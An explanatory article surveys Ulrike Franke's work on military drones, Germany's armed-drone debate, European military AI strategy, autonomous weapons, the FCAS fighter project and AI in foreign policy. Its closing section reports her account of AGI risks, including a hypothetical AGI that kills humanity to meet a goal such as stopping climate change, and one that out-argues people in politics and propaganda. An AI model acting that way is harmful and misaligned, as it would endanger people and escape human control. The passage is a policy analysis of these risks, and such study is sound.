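# Ulrike Franke on drones, military AI and Europe's strategic thinking

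## Who is Ulrike Franke, and what did her research on military drones find?

Ulrike Franke is a German security analyst in Paris who works on military drones, military AI and European defence. She has a first degree from Sciences Po, the Paris university for politics, a double master's from Sciences Po and St. Gallen in Switzerland, and a doctorate from Oxford. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank with offices across Europe, has published most of her policy papers. ECFR lists her as a senior policy fellow in its Paris office, but *Dr Ulrike Franke*, a biography from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), lists her as a senior associate fellow at both RUSI and ECFR. Neither biography dates her ECFR post. She also teaches at Sciences Po and is a policy affiliate of GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. According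 to an earlier biography on the site of the publisher GovExec, she was already affiliated with GovAI when it was a project of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

### What counts as a drone

Franke uses "drone" to mean a whole system, whereas in everyday speech it means only an aircraft with no one on board. In *Drone Proliferation* (2019), an Oxford Research Group interview, she described the system's four parts: the air vehicle and its payload, the support equipment such as a ground control station, the infrastructure (sometimes satellites and air bases), and the people who fly the vehicle and study the data it sends back. The vehicle may be flown by a remote pilot, follow a preset route, fly by itself, or combine all three. It must also be recoverable, which rules out cruise missiles and shells. Strictly, this also rules out "kamikaze drones", which destroy themselves on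 their targets.

Franke wrote *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte* (2020), a paper that covers most of the German argument about drones, with Sophie Scheidt of the Bundeswehr's think tank in Hamburg. They write that an armed drone differs from an unarmed one only in its payload. The armed models then on the market were much alike, with fixed wings spanning 15 to 25 metres, flight times of more than 30 hours and altitudes of up to 10,000 metres.

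Franke and Scheidt call a system autonomous if it can run a whole decision cycle without a human, from finding and following a target to attacking it and checking the result. A lethal autonomous weapon system, the "killer robot" of the headlines, selects and attacks targets in this way. The big armed drones of 2020 were remotely controlled, not autonomous. The American Reaper, the Chinese CH-4 and the Israeli Heron TP had some automatic flight functions, but a crew of several people operated each one and humans decided whether to fire.

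The last term is "revolution in military affairs". In *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution*, Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth use it for changes in technology, tactics, doctrine or organisation that stay within the military. They reserve "military revolution" for upheavals that also remake societies and states. Franke based her doctorate on the narrower concept but broadened it to include social change.

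### The drones nobody was writing about

In her early work, Franke largely tried to correct the public image of drones. For *The Five Most Common Media Misrepresentations of UAVs*, Franke (2013) screened the press of the major European countries and found that it wrote about drones as if nearly all were Predators, the large American aircraft that the CIA used to kill suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Readers could easily conclude that most drones are big, armed and flown from another continent, that their main job is targeted killing, that only a few Western states own them, and that they have no civilian use.

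Franke thought it unlikely that the whole world had more than about a thousand drones of the Predator's class, compared with tens of thousands of small ones, many of which soldiers launch by hand. Germany had three large Herons and hundreds of small drones. Only the United States, Britain and Israel were known to field armed drones, while open sources showed that 53 states certainly used drones of some kind and 17 probably did. A *Guardian* list presented as complete had only ten. Her best example of the confusion between armed and unarmed drones is an article in the weekly *Die Zeit* about the Euro Hawk, an unarmed aircraft that Germany then planned to buy. The article compared it to the Big Bertha howitzer of the First World War and repeated the minister's assurance that no one would send it to kill terrorists.

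Franke put the CIA's drone campaign into perspective by noting that the agency had some thirty drones, under 1 per cent of the world's total. But that share only measures how common this use of drones was, and the public was upset about what it did to people. In their later paper, Franke and Scheidt themselves cite the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimate that American drone strikes killed between 4,732 and 6,825 people in the three countries. The press had good reason to write about these strikes, although it exaggerated how typical they were.

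Franke's conference paper *A Revolution in Warfare?* examined what unarmed tactical drones did. She noted that about 70 states operated them, yet the people who announced a revolution were thinking only of armed American drones. So she studied the Bundeswehr in Afghanistan, interviewed its personnel and political officials, and asked whether drones that work at the lowest tactical level can still influence strategy and political decisions.

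Germany had used military drones for longer than most Germans knew. The Bundeswehr acquired its first surveillance drone in 1972 and flew a successor over Yugoslavia and Kosovo in the late 1990s. Franke recounts in *Red Herring & Black Swan* (2018), a magazine column, that the Bundeswehr arrived in Afghanistan with almost no drones and ended up using five types. The main drone was LUNA, a 40-kilogram aircraft that flew more than 6,000 sorties between 2003 and 2014. All five types carried cameras, and soldiers flew them from inside the country to look for roadside bombs, Taliban movements and traffic jams. In the later years, no German patrol left camp without a Heron 1 overhead. Germany had also tried to build two armed drones but gave up both. Israel Aerospace Industries took over one of the designs and turned it into the Harpy, which sold very well.

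That episode fits her account of how drones spread. She told the Oxford Research Group that American dominance was never as absolute as people made out, because it was Israel that saw the potential of unmanned aircraft in the 1980s. By 2019 more than 90 states had military drones, and China was more willing than any other country to export armed ones. Franke and Scheidt name Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq, Myanmar and Nigeria among its customers. They put the number of states using armed drones at about 20. A United Nations report from the same month, quoted by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2020), puts it at about 40. The two probably differ mostly because they use different definitions, since the higher figure includes states that were still buying armed drones.

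### The thesis: a revolution that slowed things down

Franke's doctoral thesis, *The unmanned revolution* (2018), examines whether drones are revolutionary and what happens to armed forces when people believe they are. The title refers to the belief that drones are about to change warfare fundamentally. Franke traces this belief to how quickly drones spread, their resemblance to science fiction and the secrecy around their use. She compares the United States, Britain and Germany and looks for five kinds of change: operational, doctrinal, strategic, organisational, and social or societal.

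Franke found that drones had proved their worth in operations, but that the deepest change was social, in how combatants experience war. It was the only change she was willing to call possibly revolutionary. She and Scheidt write that a drone crew, though relatively safe, may be psychologically closer to the killing than many soldiers in the theatre. A German pilot who had flown both drones and Tornado jets said that after following even a serious criminal by drone for ten minutes, one has a feeling for the man and sees that he has a wife and children. In a Tornado, he had three seconds to identify the target before he dropped the bomb.

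Franke's other main finding was that talk of a drone revolution had less effect in the United States and Britain, where it was less common, than in Germany. The intense German debate held back both the purchase of drones and military thinking about how to use them, the opposite of what she had expected.

According to the 2018 column, drones came up 102 times in Bundestag debates or written questions between 2006 and 2014, and almost half of these concerned American drones. In January 2013, a question time on the German government's own plans turned to Pakistan until a liberal member asked, "What does this have to do with our procurement plans, for God's sake?" Franke complained that criticism of the American strikes left no room for German questions, such as which conflicts the Bundeswehr would face and how it would use an armed drone in them. Even the Bundeswehr's doctrinal documents had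 few answers to these questions. She did not object to the criticism itself, and she considers parts of the American strikes illegal.

The debate does not explain the whole German delay, though. By Franke's own account, the earlier projects failed because of budget cuts after the Cold War and unrealistic technical hopes, and the Euro Hawk failed in 2013 after costing about half a billion euros. Three countries are also a small sample, and Germany differs from the other two in more than its newspaper coverage, since the Bundestag must approve every military deployment abroad. The finding is strongest for the years after 2012, when the Bundeswehr wanted a particular weapon and politicians kept putting off the decision.

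### Ten years of argument over one aircraft

The dispute began in 2012, when the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, backed armed drones. In the same year SWP (2012), a Berlin institute that advises the government on foreign policy, called for a public debate on whether Germany should choose to do without them. By the Bundestag's first expert hearing, in June 2014, almost 150 organisations supported the campaign against armed drones, according to the statement Marischka (2014) submitted. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats postponed the decision in 2017 and split it in two the following year. On 13 June 2018 the budget committee agreed to lease the Heron TP, which can carry missiles, as DW's *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones* (2018) reported. The missiles would need a separate vote, after a thorough legal and ethical review.

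The review took place in 2020, with public discussions at the defence ministry and another expert hearing in October. By then Franke was co-hosting "Sicherheitshalber" (roughly, "to be on the safe side"), a German podcast on security policy that was already running in January 2019. Her co-hosts are the journalist Thomas Wiegold and two political scientists from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, Carlo Masala and Frank Sauer. In their description on Podnews, the hosts say that the German security debate leaves much to be desired and that the podcast is there to help. The podcast was still running in March 2026, when episode 105 came out, according to Audible's *Sicherheitshalber* page.

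Episode 28 of the podcast Sicherheitshalber, from spring 2020, includes well over an hour on armed drones. The show notes list nine questions, from whether the weapons protect soldiers to whether they are a first step towards autonomous war. Franke's paper with Scheidt, in print by June, answers practically the same nine. She thought that armed drones protect troops, that most of the objections concern how a state uses them, and that Germany had the means to control that use.

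The Bundeswehr's main argument for armed drones was, from the start, that they would protect soldiers. If a patrol comes under fire, the crew of an unarmed drone can give information but cannot intervene. A jet may be far away and usually carries a bigger bomb than the situation calls for. Opponents rarely denied the benefit. The Green member of parliament Katja Keul told the Bundestag that it was too small to justify the risks, since soldiers in a firefight could already call on reconnaissance drones and manned aircraft.

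The most serious of those risks was that drones would tempt governments to use force, because a government that puts none of its own soldiers in danger has less reason to look for another way out of a crisis. The Bundestag's technology-assessment office noted this worry as early as 2012, in TAB-Brief's *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung unbemannter Systeme*. Jutta Weber, who studies technology at Paderborn, was more pointed in Universität Paderborn's interview *Technikforscherin Prof. Dr. Jutta Weber über die Gefahren von Kampfdrohnen*. She said that drones are seductive because they let a state intervene quickly and discreetly anywhere in the world, but that they do not deliver the promised results.

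In *Drohnenkrieg*, a magazine article that takes the objections to armed drones one at a time, Franke (2021) answered "vielleicht" (perhaps) to the question of whether owning them makes a state readier to go to war. She argued that drones cannot conquer territory, so an operation that uses nothing else is limited by definition. In Germany's case, she found it unlikely, though not impossible, that a cautious Bundestag would abandon its scruples for a handful of Heron TPs, and German crews would have to deploy to the theatre and share some of the danger. She also drew on Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu's argument that if drones make intervention easier, they make humanitarian intervention easier as well. This accepts the opponents' premise, which is also partly supported by a study that Franke and Scheidt cite. The study found that drones make counter-terrorism operations easier and therefore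 potentially more likely, while their effect on wars between states is unclear. The case against the objection then rests on parliamentary control. Franke and Scheidt acknowledge this when they write that fear of a warlike Bundestag has more to do with trust in politics than with drones, so their argument offers little to readers who lack that trust.

Franke had better evidence on targeted killing and civilian deaths. She gave four reasons why civilians die in drone strikes: the technology fails, the information is wrong, something unexpected happens, or commanders accept their deaths. She saw no sign that drones do worse than manned aircraft on the first three, and they may do better, since their crews can watch for longer and strike as soon as they see a target. The fourth depends on orders. British drones in Afghanistan flew under a rule of no civilian casualties and killed fewer civilians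 per mission than American drones in Pakistan, though the comparison is loose because the two campaigns had different purposes. A closer comparison is within Afghanistan, where civilian deaths from American strikes fell after President Obama changed the rules. Franke concluded that Germans should debate their own rules of engagement, and she and Scheidt wanted the government to keep saying plainly that it rejects targeted killing outside armed conflict.

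Another objection concerned autonomy. After Social Democrats on the defence committee publicly supported armed drones in October 2020, Forum DL21 (2020), a group on the party's left, warned that fully automated weapons were getting closer. Franke replied that armed drones are the first step to autonomous war only if you go on to buy autonomous weapons. She is right that people fly the Heron TP and fire its missiles, but the objection was mainly about where the purchase would lead. She also agreed that weapons in general were becoming more autonomous, but wanted a separate debate about that.

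The Social Democrats' leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, stopped the purchase anyway, arguing that the country had not discussed it enough. His party had given the same reason four years earlier, and since 2012 there had been two expert hearings and hundreds of parliamentary questions. Franke was scathing, and asked whether there would ever be enough debate or whether the demand was a delaying tactic. But her own 2018 column gave his argument some support, because in it she complained that Germany had spent years discussing the wrong drones. The country had debated drones at length and still left the practical questions open.

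Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the stalemate. On 6 April 2022, six weeks into the war, the Bundestag's budget committee approved about €150 million to arm the Heron TP, as Jennings (2022) reported. The Social Democrats now led the government, with the Greens as partners. The money would buy 60 missiles for training and 80 for possible combat, according to Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* (2022). Overt Defense (2022) noted that the draft resolution made protecting soldiers the guiding principle, which had been the Bundeswehr's argument all along. The resolution also required parliament to explicitly approve any use of the armed drones on deployment. Franke and Scheidt had advised against this, arguing that parliament should approve or reject a mission and leave the choice of weapons to the executive.

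In February 2026 the same committee approved a first order of kamikaze drones, worth €540 million, from the German firms Helsing and Stark Defence. Tens of thousands are to follow, according to dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026). Franke had pointed out in 2021 that such weapons are comparatively autonomous. The opponents were therefore right that Germany would move towards more autonomous weapons, although the war in Ukraine is a more likely cause than the few aircraft leased from Israel.

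## Why did she fault European military thinking on AI, and where does she stand on autonomous weapons?

In December 2019, Franke criticized European thinking on military AI in ECFR's *Not smart enough*, her main paper on the subject. She complained that European governments were writing AI strategies that hardly mentioned the armed forces, and that when they did discuss AI in war, they discussed little except killer robots. She later asked Germans to debate autonomous weapons separately from the Heron TP.

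She worked from official documents, interviews, private conversations and reports on what defence companies were building. She also drew on a closed workshop that ECFR held in September 2019 with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats and helped pay for the paper.

### A double neglect

By late 2019, at least eight EU members, including Britain, which was still a member, had published AI strategies, and at least nine more were writing one. Many of these strategies left out the military. The experts who did study military AI looked at the United States, China and to some extent Russia, probably because they thought Europe unimportant. Franke called these two gaps a "double neglect". As a result, little was known about how European forces planned to use AI, although European companies were already putting it into weapons.

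She mostly used "AI" to mean machine learning, in which computers learn how to act instead of following instructions that people wrote. She saw it as something that improves other systems, not as a weapon or even a single technology.

She also distinguished AI, a system's ability to work out the best way to reach its goal, from autonomy, its freedom to act. The two usually increase together because, as she told Brzozowski in *Autonomous weapons, AI are future of defence but require ethical debate*, nobody wants "a dumb system running around with a lot of freedom". But a very capable system can have almost no freedom, such as one that sorts photographs and leaves every decision to an analyst.

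Most of the uses she lists are not lethal. In intelligence work, software can search the hundreds of thousands of hours of video that American drones have recorded. The Pentagon brought in Google and other firms for this in 2017 under Project Maven. Software can also compare two photographs of the same place and pick out changes that may indicate a hidden bomb. In logistics, it can use sensor readings from an aircraft to predict when a part will need replacing.

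Franke thought such gains useful, especially for armies short of money, but she reserved "ground-breaking" for technology that lets a force do something new. Her best candidate was swarming. No human could steer every drone in a large swarm, so the drones need sensors and algorithms to react to each other. She quoted the American analyst Paul Scharre, who expects swarms to make numbers decisive again because a swarm can scatter, regroup and attack from another side, and gives the enemy no formation to surround. Her evidence came from forecasts and military trials, as she had no combat examples.

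### France, Germany and Britain

Franke had begun comparing national strategies earlier in 2019 in *Machine politics*, written with Paola Sartori, then a researcher at the Italian think tank Istituto Affari Internazionali. They compared France, Germany and Italy and found that many European states were holding two discussions at once. The public one was about arms control, while defence companies discussed how to build AI into their products. Italy's strategy was still a draft and dealt mostly with the economy and public services. Franke's December comparison covered Britain instead of Italy.

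France was the keenest on military AI of the three countries Franke examined. A team under Cédric Villani, an AI expert and member of parliament, wrote its national AI strategy of March 2018 and made defence one of four priority sectors. The team included an engineer from the defence procurement agency. The defence ministry planned to invest €100 million a year in AI research, and in September 2019 it published a 34-page strategy on military AI, the first in Europe. In it, the ministry described the United States and China as AI "superpowers", placed France in a "second circle" with Germany, Britain, Israel, Japan and a few others, and worried a good deal about depending on foreign companies.

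Germany's national AI strategy of November 2018 covers almost everything AI might affect in its 47 pages, but it has only one sentence on defence, which leaves military research to the ministry responsible. The ministries for research, the economy and labour led the drafting, while the defence ministry was only consulted. Franke still thought the omission typical of German caution. A report for NATO's parliamentary assembly had found that the NATO members that lead in science were investing heavily in military AI, "with the possible exception of Germany".

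In October 2019, the German army's concepts office unexpectedly published a position paper of its own. The office proposed using AI for image recognition, maintenance, personnel management and training, and the only new weapons it discussed were small drones. One author told Franke privately that the ministry was not particularly pleased.

Britain had many military AI projects but no strategy connecting them. After a freedom of information request in late 2018, the defence ministry disclosed AI work that included a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI. The ministry's planners had put AI first on a list of 16 strategic challenges. But Britain's national AI documents mentioned only one military use, autonomous weapons, which the government defined as machines that understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any conceivable weapon meets that standard,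 so Britain could build very autonomous weapons and still deny having any. A House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt the definition other countries used, but the government refused.

This evidence shows more about what governments were willing to write down than about what their armed forces could do. Franke gives no German or British budget to compare with the French €100 million, and the only evidence of the ministry's displeasure is one anonymous remark. But she was mainly criticising European thinking, and official strategies are a reasonable place to look for it.

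She proposed that the European Commission write a coordinating strategy for military AI, much as it already did for civilian AI. The Commission would suggest joint work, such as shared systems for training algorithms, and set red lines on the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons. Member states would then respond with their own plans.

### Flash wars and the trouble with a ban

Franke called the campaign against killer robots "laudable" but thought it had narrowed the public debate to one extreme use of AI. She had contributed to that debate in 2018 with *Flash Wars*, an ECFR commentary timed for a UN meeting in Geneva.

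The title comes from the "flash crashes" of automated finance, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse faster than people can respond. Autonomous weapons might misread each other's signals in the same way. Franke told Liechtenstein (2019), in *We are facing an increasing danger of a potential arms race*, that the result could be a war that escalates out of control within seconds. She thought the danger was greatest in cyberspace, where nothing physical slows an attack. She had no example of a flash war and relied on the analogy with finance. A stock exchange can suspend trading, however, and a similar pause would be harder to arrange between enemies.

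Speed also encourages an arms race. If one state gains an advantage from weapons that react faster than people can, its rivals may feel they have to adopt them too, even if they would rather not.

She reported the legal question of whether software could tell civilians from combatants and weigh harm to civilians against military gain. The technical problem is that people cannot fully follow the reasoning of a system that has learned from data, so its mistakes are hard to foresee. In her favourite example, a civilian one, the American Civil Liberties Union tested a facial recognition system on members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour, to criminals.

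She considered the ethical objection the most important. For centuries, weapons have put more and more distance between soldiers and killing, but autonomous ones could take the human out of the decision entirely. She quoted her podcast co-host Frank Sauer, who believes that a society that allows this risks giving up its most basic values. She also reported the counterargument that machines do not kill out of hatred or panic, and might spare civilians because they can process more information. But hopes of programming the laws of war into them had faded.

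Franke told Brzozowski that she had "a lot of sympathy" for people who want to ban autonomous weapons, but she was sceptical of a ban. Germany already relied on the Patriot and MANTIS air-defence systems, which shoot down missiles without a person approving each shot, because no person would be fast enough. Armed forces also had good reasons to want more autonomy. For example, a drone that needs no radio link to a pilot is harder to detect. She doubted that anyone could clearly define which weapons to ban, or that every weapon with some autonomy should be banned. She also worried that states would ban something very specific, celebrate, and overlook the loopholes. She preferred norms and rules on use, and said that AI surveillance scared her more for the moment, since it was already making mistakes every day.

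Supporters of a treaty have a good answer on air defence: a ban could exempt systems that protect people by shooting only at incoming munitions, so Patriot would not be an obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, an article whose subtitle calls for a ban now, mainly concerns mobile weapons that search for and attack targets on their own. Franke's account of the arms race also helps the case for a treaty, because voluntary norms are unlikely to restrain states that follow their rivals out of fear, though she did not think an agreement would remove that fear either.

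Sauer has a better answer to the problem of drawing lines in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, where he asks what the human must decide and what the machine may do in a given situation. He doesn't try to define a class of weapons, because he expects almost every weapon to be able to select and attack targets at the push of a button. He argues that people must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, control them and answer for them. A frigate may therefore defend itself automatically against hypersonic missiles, but a kamikaze drone that infantry use in a city may not choose its own targets. He wants Germany to do without weapons that cannot meet this standard, and without any designed to hunt people by their faces, gait or body heat.

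This would fill a gap in Franke's proposal, because she asked the EU for red lines without saying what they should be. The difficulty she saw in a ban also applies to red lines.

Sauer does not want to wait for a treaty either. He thought agreement at the UN was out of reach even before Russia invaded Ukraine, and wanted Germany to adopt national rules first and then argue for them abroad. SWP's 2019 report *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* similarly recommended that the defence ministry define "human control" in a strategic document and that EU members take a common position. Franke had cited this report as typical of Germany's preoccupation with regulation, but it too called for the ministry to put its thinking on paper.

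The UN talks have gone about as badly as sceptics expected. On 21 November 2026, after a week in Geneva, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They meet under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Brazil, had proposed negotiating a treaty.

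According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night of the talks. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. Løvold, whose publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, wants supporters to pursue one elsewhere.

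A binding treaty is probably achievable, because most of the countries at the Geneva talks supported binding rules. But a treaty without Russia and the United States would leave out two of the states most likely to drive the arms race Franke fears. She prefers to work through norms, an approach that has produced documents such as the non-binding political declaration on responsible military AI that Germany endorsed at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

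### What governments have done since

In 2019, Franke thought it unlikely that Germany's defence ministry would publicly develop a strategy for military AI. The ministry now has a chief AI officer and a 46-page AI concept with a road map, according to Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the government's April 2026 answers to questions from the far-right AfD. Asked what it had learned from the long dispute over armed drones, the government replied that AI-supported weapons are necessary for the armed forces' future and their ability to defend the country.

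It rejects fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and wants an international ban on them. It also seeks rules for weapons that have autonomous functions but remain under human control. This is close to the mix of red lines and norms Franke had in mind.

The government gave less substantial answers to the harder questions. Asked who is responsible if a software error leads an autonomous system to attack civilians, it said only that this depends on the individual case. Asked whether its insistence on human control could weaken defences against drone swarms, it saw no danger and said that the Bundeswehr always uses AI lawfully. The AfD also asked whether Germany had anything like AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency. The government said yes and named the chief AI officer.

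NATO also has an AI strategy, which it has already revised, and the German government treats the strategy's principles for responsible use as guidance for all the allies. The EU has acted mostly through funding. In 2019 it planned to reserve up to 8 per cent of the European Defence Fund for disruptive technologies. The AfD's members noted in the preamble to their questions that the EU tries to enforce minimum ethical standards in the arms projects it funds, but deliberately left defence out of its AI Act, the main EU law on AI. These measures amount to much less than the common strategy Franke wanted from the Commission.

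### What brought down FCAS

Franke's most specific warning in 2019 was about the Future Combat Air System, the French, German and Spanish project for a fighter that flies with a swarm of autonomous drones. She thought the project "could soon run into problems" if France pushed ahead with military AI, perhaps as far as lethal autonomous weapons, and Germany did not. In June 2026 France and Germany gave up the joint fighter because the companies could not settle their disagreements, according to Daily Sabah's *France, Germany scrap joint fighter jet project amid industry dispute* (2026).

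AI had very little to do with the quarrel over FCAS, which Franke had explained at the end of 2025 in ECFR's *The trouble with FCAS*. The French manufacturer Dassault led the work on the fighter and took this to mean that it would choose the subcontractors and share little of its intellectual property. Airbus, which represented Germany, wanted to share knowledge because Germany hoped to learn how to build such an aircraft. The French suspected the Germans of trying to take their know-how, while the Germans suspected that France wanted someone else to pay for a French plane.

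Dassault also had less and less reason to compromise, because its existing fighter, the Rafale, had become an export success and made up two-thirds of France's €27 billion in arms exports in 2022. France and Germany disagreed about exports and about the aircraft itself. France wanted a lighter one that could fly from its carriers, while Germany wanted a heavier one with a longer range. Franke mentions AI only as something the new generation of fighters will use. She would have been well placed to notice a dispute about AI, because she sits, unpaid, on a group that Airbus set up to discuss how FCAS can use new technologies responsibly, although this also ties her to one of the two companies in the quarrel.

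The French and German governments share the blame for the joint fighter's failure, because governments decide what an aircraft is for and these two had not agreed. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and fly from an aircraft carrier, and that Germany currently did not, according to a policy brief from CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed industry and said that the governments' "hands were tied" (Noll, 2026, *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma*). Franke gives weight to both causes. She sees differing military requirements behind the troubles of the fighter and of a joint tank, and in June she said that the companies "never really had the incentive to properly work together" (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *End of FCAS 'flagship project' marks setback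 for Franco-German cooperation*).

She was right that FCAS was fragile but wrong about why. There were signs against her theory at the time. Her own 2018 commentary described France and Germany arguing for the same compromise on autonomous weapons at the UN, and Sauer says they were close partners there for years. In 2019 she worried that Germany thought too little about military matters, but by her later account, Berlin began to question parts of FCAS after 2022 because it had started to think more about such matters.

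A dispute over autonomy may still come. Tran (2026) reported in *From Fighter to Cloud* that on 10 June 2026 Merz proposed building future cooperation around the "combat cloud", the network meant to connect the fighter with its drones and other forces. Work on such a network will probably raise the question of how much to leave to software. Franke had foreseen in 2025 that the cloud might be all that survived of FCAS. She called it a worthy endeavour, but "hardly the ambitious idea that FCAS was".

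## What did she want Europe to do about AI in its foreign policy?

In 2021 Franke extended her criticism from defence to foreign policy. She argued in two papers that AI was changing how much power states have over each other, while the EU still treated it as an economic, social and regulatory matter. *Artificial divide*, which ECFR published in January, deals with cooperation between Europe and the United States. *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy*, which she wrote in June for the European Parliament's special committee on AI, also covers China, private companies and the more distant future.

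### Ethics, China and the trouble with cooperation

In January 2021, as Joe Biden was about to become president, calls for transatlantic cooperation on AI were growing. Franke noticed that the United States and Europe wanted it for different reasons.

Many European states were mainly worried about ethics. AI can be biased. For example, software in Florida's criminal justice system labelled black defendants "high risk" at nearly twice the rate of white ones. It may be wrong to leave some decisions, such as a judge's or a soldier's, to a machine even if it works perfectly. A government can also use sound technology for a bad purpose, such as watching and oppressing a minority. Americans discussed ethics too, but they were more worried that AI would give China an economic and military edge. American researchers wanted the allies to screen investments together and restrict exports so that China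 would keep depending on imported AI chips.

Franke saw four obstacles. Donald Trump had threatened to leave NATO and had openly criticised the EU, which made Europeans wonder whether they had lost their main partner. She expected trust to return eventually, but thought American interest in Europe had been declining since Barack Obama's presidency.

The Trump years had also made Europeans keener on digital sovereignty, the aim of Europe having its own technological capabilities and depending less on foreign firms, by which they mostly meant American ones such as Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. For the same reason, few Europeans wanted to join a front against China. France thought about AI in terms of power more than any other EU country did, but it was also among the most sceptical of the United States, and its AI strategy warned against becoming a digital colony of American or Chinese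 giants. The last obstacle was Brexit, because the EU could no longer speak for Britain, home of the leading AI lab DeepMind, and any agreement would therefore need three parties.

Franke's most original point was that Europe might have to choose between spreading ethical AI and using it as a selling point. Many EU policymakers hoped that people who worried about biased or intrusive systems would prefer AI "made in Europe". But if Europeans want everyone to use ethical AI, they should work with a partner as powerful as the United States, and if the Americans adopt the same standards, European products will no longer stand out.

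She did not resolve this tension. In her June study she repeated the warning, but she also recommended that the EU persuade other countries to adopt its standards, and she expected Europe to gain a commercial advantage from leading the way. The two aims may be easier to combine than she suggested, since European firms that already meet a standard have a head start, though probably a temporary one, when other countries adopt it.

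She suggested starting with military AI that has nothing to do with combat, because it is uncontroversial. Cooperation on autonomous weapons looked unpromising because the allies disagreed about them at the UN. Her main example was predictive maintenance, which she had described in 2019 and which forecasts when aircraft parts will wear out. It makes armed forces cheaper to run, and if the allies developed it within NATO, they would also get used to common procedures. This mattered to Franke because she feared that if the Americans adopted AI much faster than the Europeans, their systems might no longer work together.

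The proposal is sensible but modest. She named no joint project and did not estimate the savings. She noted that Dassault already used predictive maintenance on the Rafale and that the US Army was developing it with IBM. Cooperation would therefore probably require manufacturers to share data about their equipment, and the quarrel over FCAS shows how reluctant they can be to share.

### Why rules are part of the power struggle

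In the June study, Franke argued that the EU could not stay out of the contest over AI and simply make good rules, because "the technological is geopolitical". If the EU breaks up American technology companies or shuts Chinese companies out of European telecoms networks, it affects the competition between the United States and China, whether it means to or not.

EU officials explained how their rules affect the rest of the world by the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become a model elsewhere because firms want access to the EU market. The usual example is the EU's data protection law. Calderaro and Blumfelde (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and EU security*, point out that companies with users in the EU have to comply with it wherever they are based. Franke did not deny that the effect exists, but she objected that people in Brussels treated it as automatic and so gave little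 thought to how other governments would react.

Later events support her. According to ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, published after July 2025, Trump threatened to restrict exports of AI chips to make the EU water down its digital rules. Access to the European market gives the EU influence over companies, but the United States can pressure the EU if Europe needs American chips.

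### Six ways AI could shift power

The study described six ways in which AI could change the balance of power. The most important for Europe was competition between the United States and China, in which it might have to take sides. Franke thought the Americans were slightly ahead, mainly because they attracted talent from abroad and led in chips. She also reported a bleaker prediction by Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China. He expected most countries to be unable to tax the big AI companies and to end up living on subsidies from whichever of the two powers supplied their software.

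AI might also strengthen authoritarian governments. Franke quoted the researcher Nicholas Wright, who argued that AI surveillance could let big, advanced countries make their citizens rich and still control them. If so, liberal democracy would have a serious rival. China was already exporting such systems, for instance facial recognition to Zimbabwe and Malaysia. Franke added that much surveillance does not need AI.

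Franke supported digital sovereignty but warned that it could become AI nationalism "in a European disguise". She took the idea of "AI nationalism" from the British investor Ian Hogarth, who feared that states would block foreign takeovers of their AI companies or even nationalise them. Britain was already considering whether to stop the American company Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Washington had pressed the Dutch firm ASML not to sell chipmaking machines to China.

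Power was also moving from states to companies. In 2012 Google blacked out its logo for a day and linked to an appeal to oppose an anti-piracy bill in the US Congress. Millions clicked on the link, and the bill failed. Armed forces had helped pay for early AI research, but by 2021 they were customers with little say over its direction. Franke admitted that the EU could do little about this shift, since the largest firms were American and increasingly Chinese.

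She added a nuclear danger to the military uses of AI she had described in 2019. Sensors combined with AI analysis might make submarines easy to find. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on submarines that can strike back after an attack, so a state that feared losing them would have reason to act early in a crisis. None of the AI systems she surveyed seemed to give any country an overwhelming advantage, but she thought belief in such an advantage could be enough to start an arms race.

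### Artificial general intelligence

The last of the six was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn or do any intellectual task a human can. In her 2019 ECFR paper, Franke wrote that general AI remained science fiction, "for now". The June study is inconsistent. Early on, she again places AGI in the realm of science fiction, but twenty pages later she warns against dismissing it as such, "as unlikely as it sounds".

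She gave two reasons to take it seriously. OpenAI, which had built the language model GPT-3, had made safe AGI its stated goal. Experts also thought AGI was possible. In one survey, machine-learning researchers saw a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. In another, experts put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

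Franke relied on the AI-risk researcher Stuart Armstrong for her account of what an AGI could do. He imagined a machine that could do research in hundreds of fields at once and speak as persuasively as a person who had spent a year preparing each reply. Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, not their strength, so a machine that could outthink people in economics, politics and propaganda would be more dangerous than a very strong robot.

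Franke described three dangers:

- An AGI could threaten humanity's survival without being evil, because it need not share human values. If people told it to stop climate change, it might kill them all, which would indeed end man-made climate change.
- If people could control an AGI, the state or company that owned it would gain unrivalled power. Researchers at Oxford had proposed ways to share the profits, but Franke doubted that anyone could easily rein in the political power.
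- A state that believed a rival was close to AGI might attack first. Franke seems to have thought this the likeliest of the three, because a rumour would be enough.

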